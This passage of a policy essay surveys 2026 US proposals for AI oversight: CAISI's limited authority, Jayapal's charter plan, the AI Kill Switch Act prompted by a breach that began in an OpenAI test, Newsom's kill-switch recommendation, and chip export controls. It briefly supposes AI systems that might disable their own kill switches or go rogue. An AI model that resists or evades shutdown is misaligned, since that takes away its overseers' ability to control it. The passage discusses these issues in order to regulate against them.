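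Competition may well produce better tests. But FAI expects developers to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, and developers would have just as much reason to avoid strict ones. The threat of losing a federal license is meant to prevent this. The threat will work only if someone in the government can recognize a bad assessment.

The obvious candidate for an AI agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's small model-testing group. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as having some of the best technical staff in Washington but no power to make anyone listen. CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the administration forced the model offline, and to have had little effect on that decision. The senators' 2023 plan for an independent body with real powers would have addressed this problem directly, although the body would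 first have had to hire people as good as CAISI's.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would license companies instead of models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while smaller ones would apply to a new authority. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, an idea Wiener dropped in 2024 after startups protested. Jayapal's plan is still a framework and doesn't define "AI company". Anyone drafting a bill from it would first have to decide who holds the license, which is much the same question Ossoff asked Smith in 2023.

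### The return of the kill switch

The shutdown requirement was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and none of the later state laws includes one. Critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. CSIS, whose study runs through June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost support.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

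This is stronger than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut their models down but left it to the attorney general to ask a court for an order. There are two tests for coverage. The first resembles SB 1047's and requires that training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The second is that the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, the cost test will exclude increasingly capable systems, as SB 1047's would have done.

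The bill may also not cover the kind of event that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid punishing companies for finding dangerous behavior in a laboratory. They could keep that protection and still cover tests that affect systems outside the laboratory, but the current wording leaves it unclear whether such incidents are covered.

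Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January. It is in the House Homeland Security Committee.

California may revive the idea too. This autumn Newsom recommended that the state require kill switches that a company's own AI can't disable, and be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. He vetoed SB 1047, but he is now asking for one of its most controversial duties, along with a power to order shutdowns that Wiener's final bill did not include. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, welcomes it in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* as much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. The legislature does not return until 7 December, so it is too early to say how much of the plan will pass.

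Nobody has revived the duty on cluster operators to check all large customers. The federal government has instead addressed part of the problem through export controls. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, a practice that worried Blumenthal in 2023.

The administration had earlier loosened the controls themselves. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A scandal this autumn over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset turned many in Congress against such sales. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese customers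 remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Congress may therefore send the president the framework's export restrictions before any of the new rules for developers.
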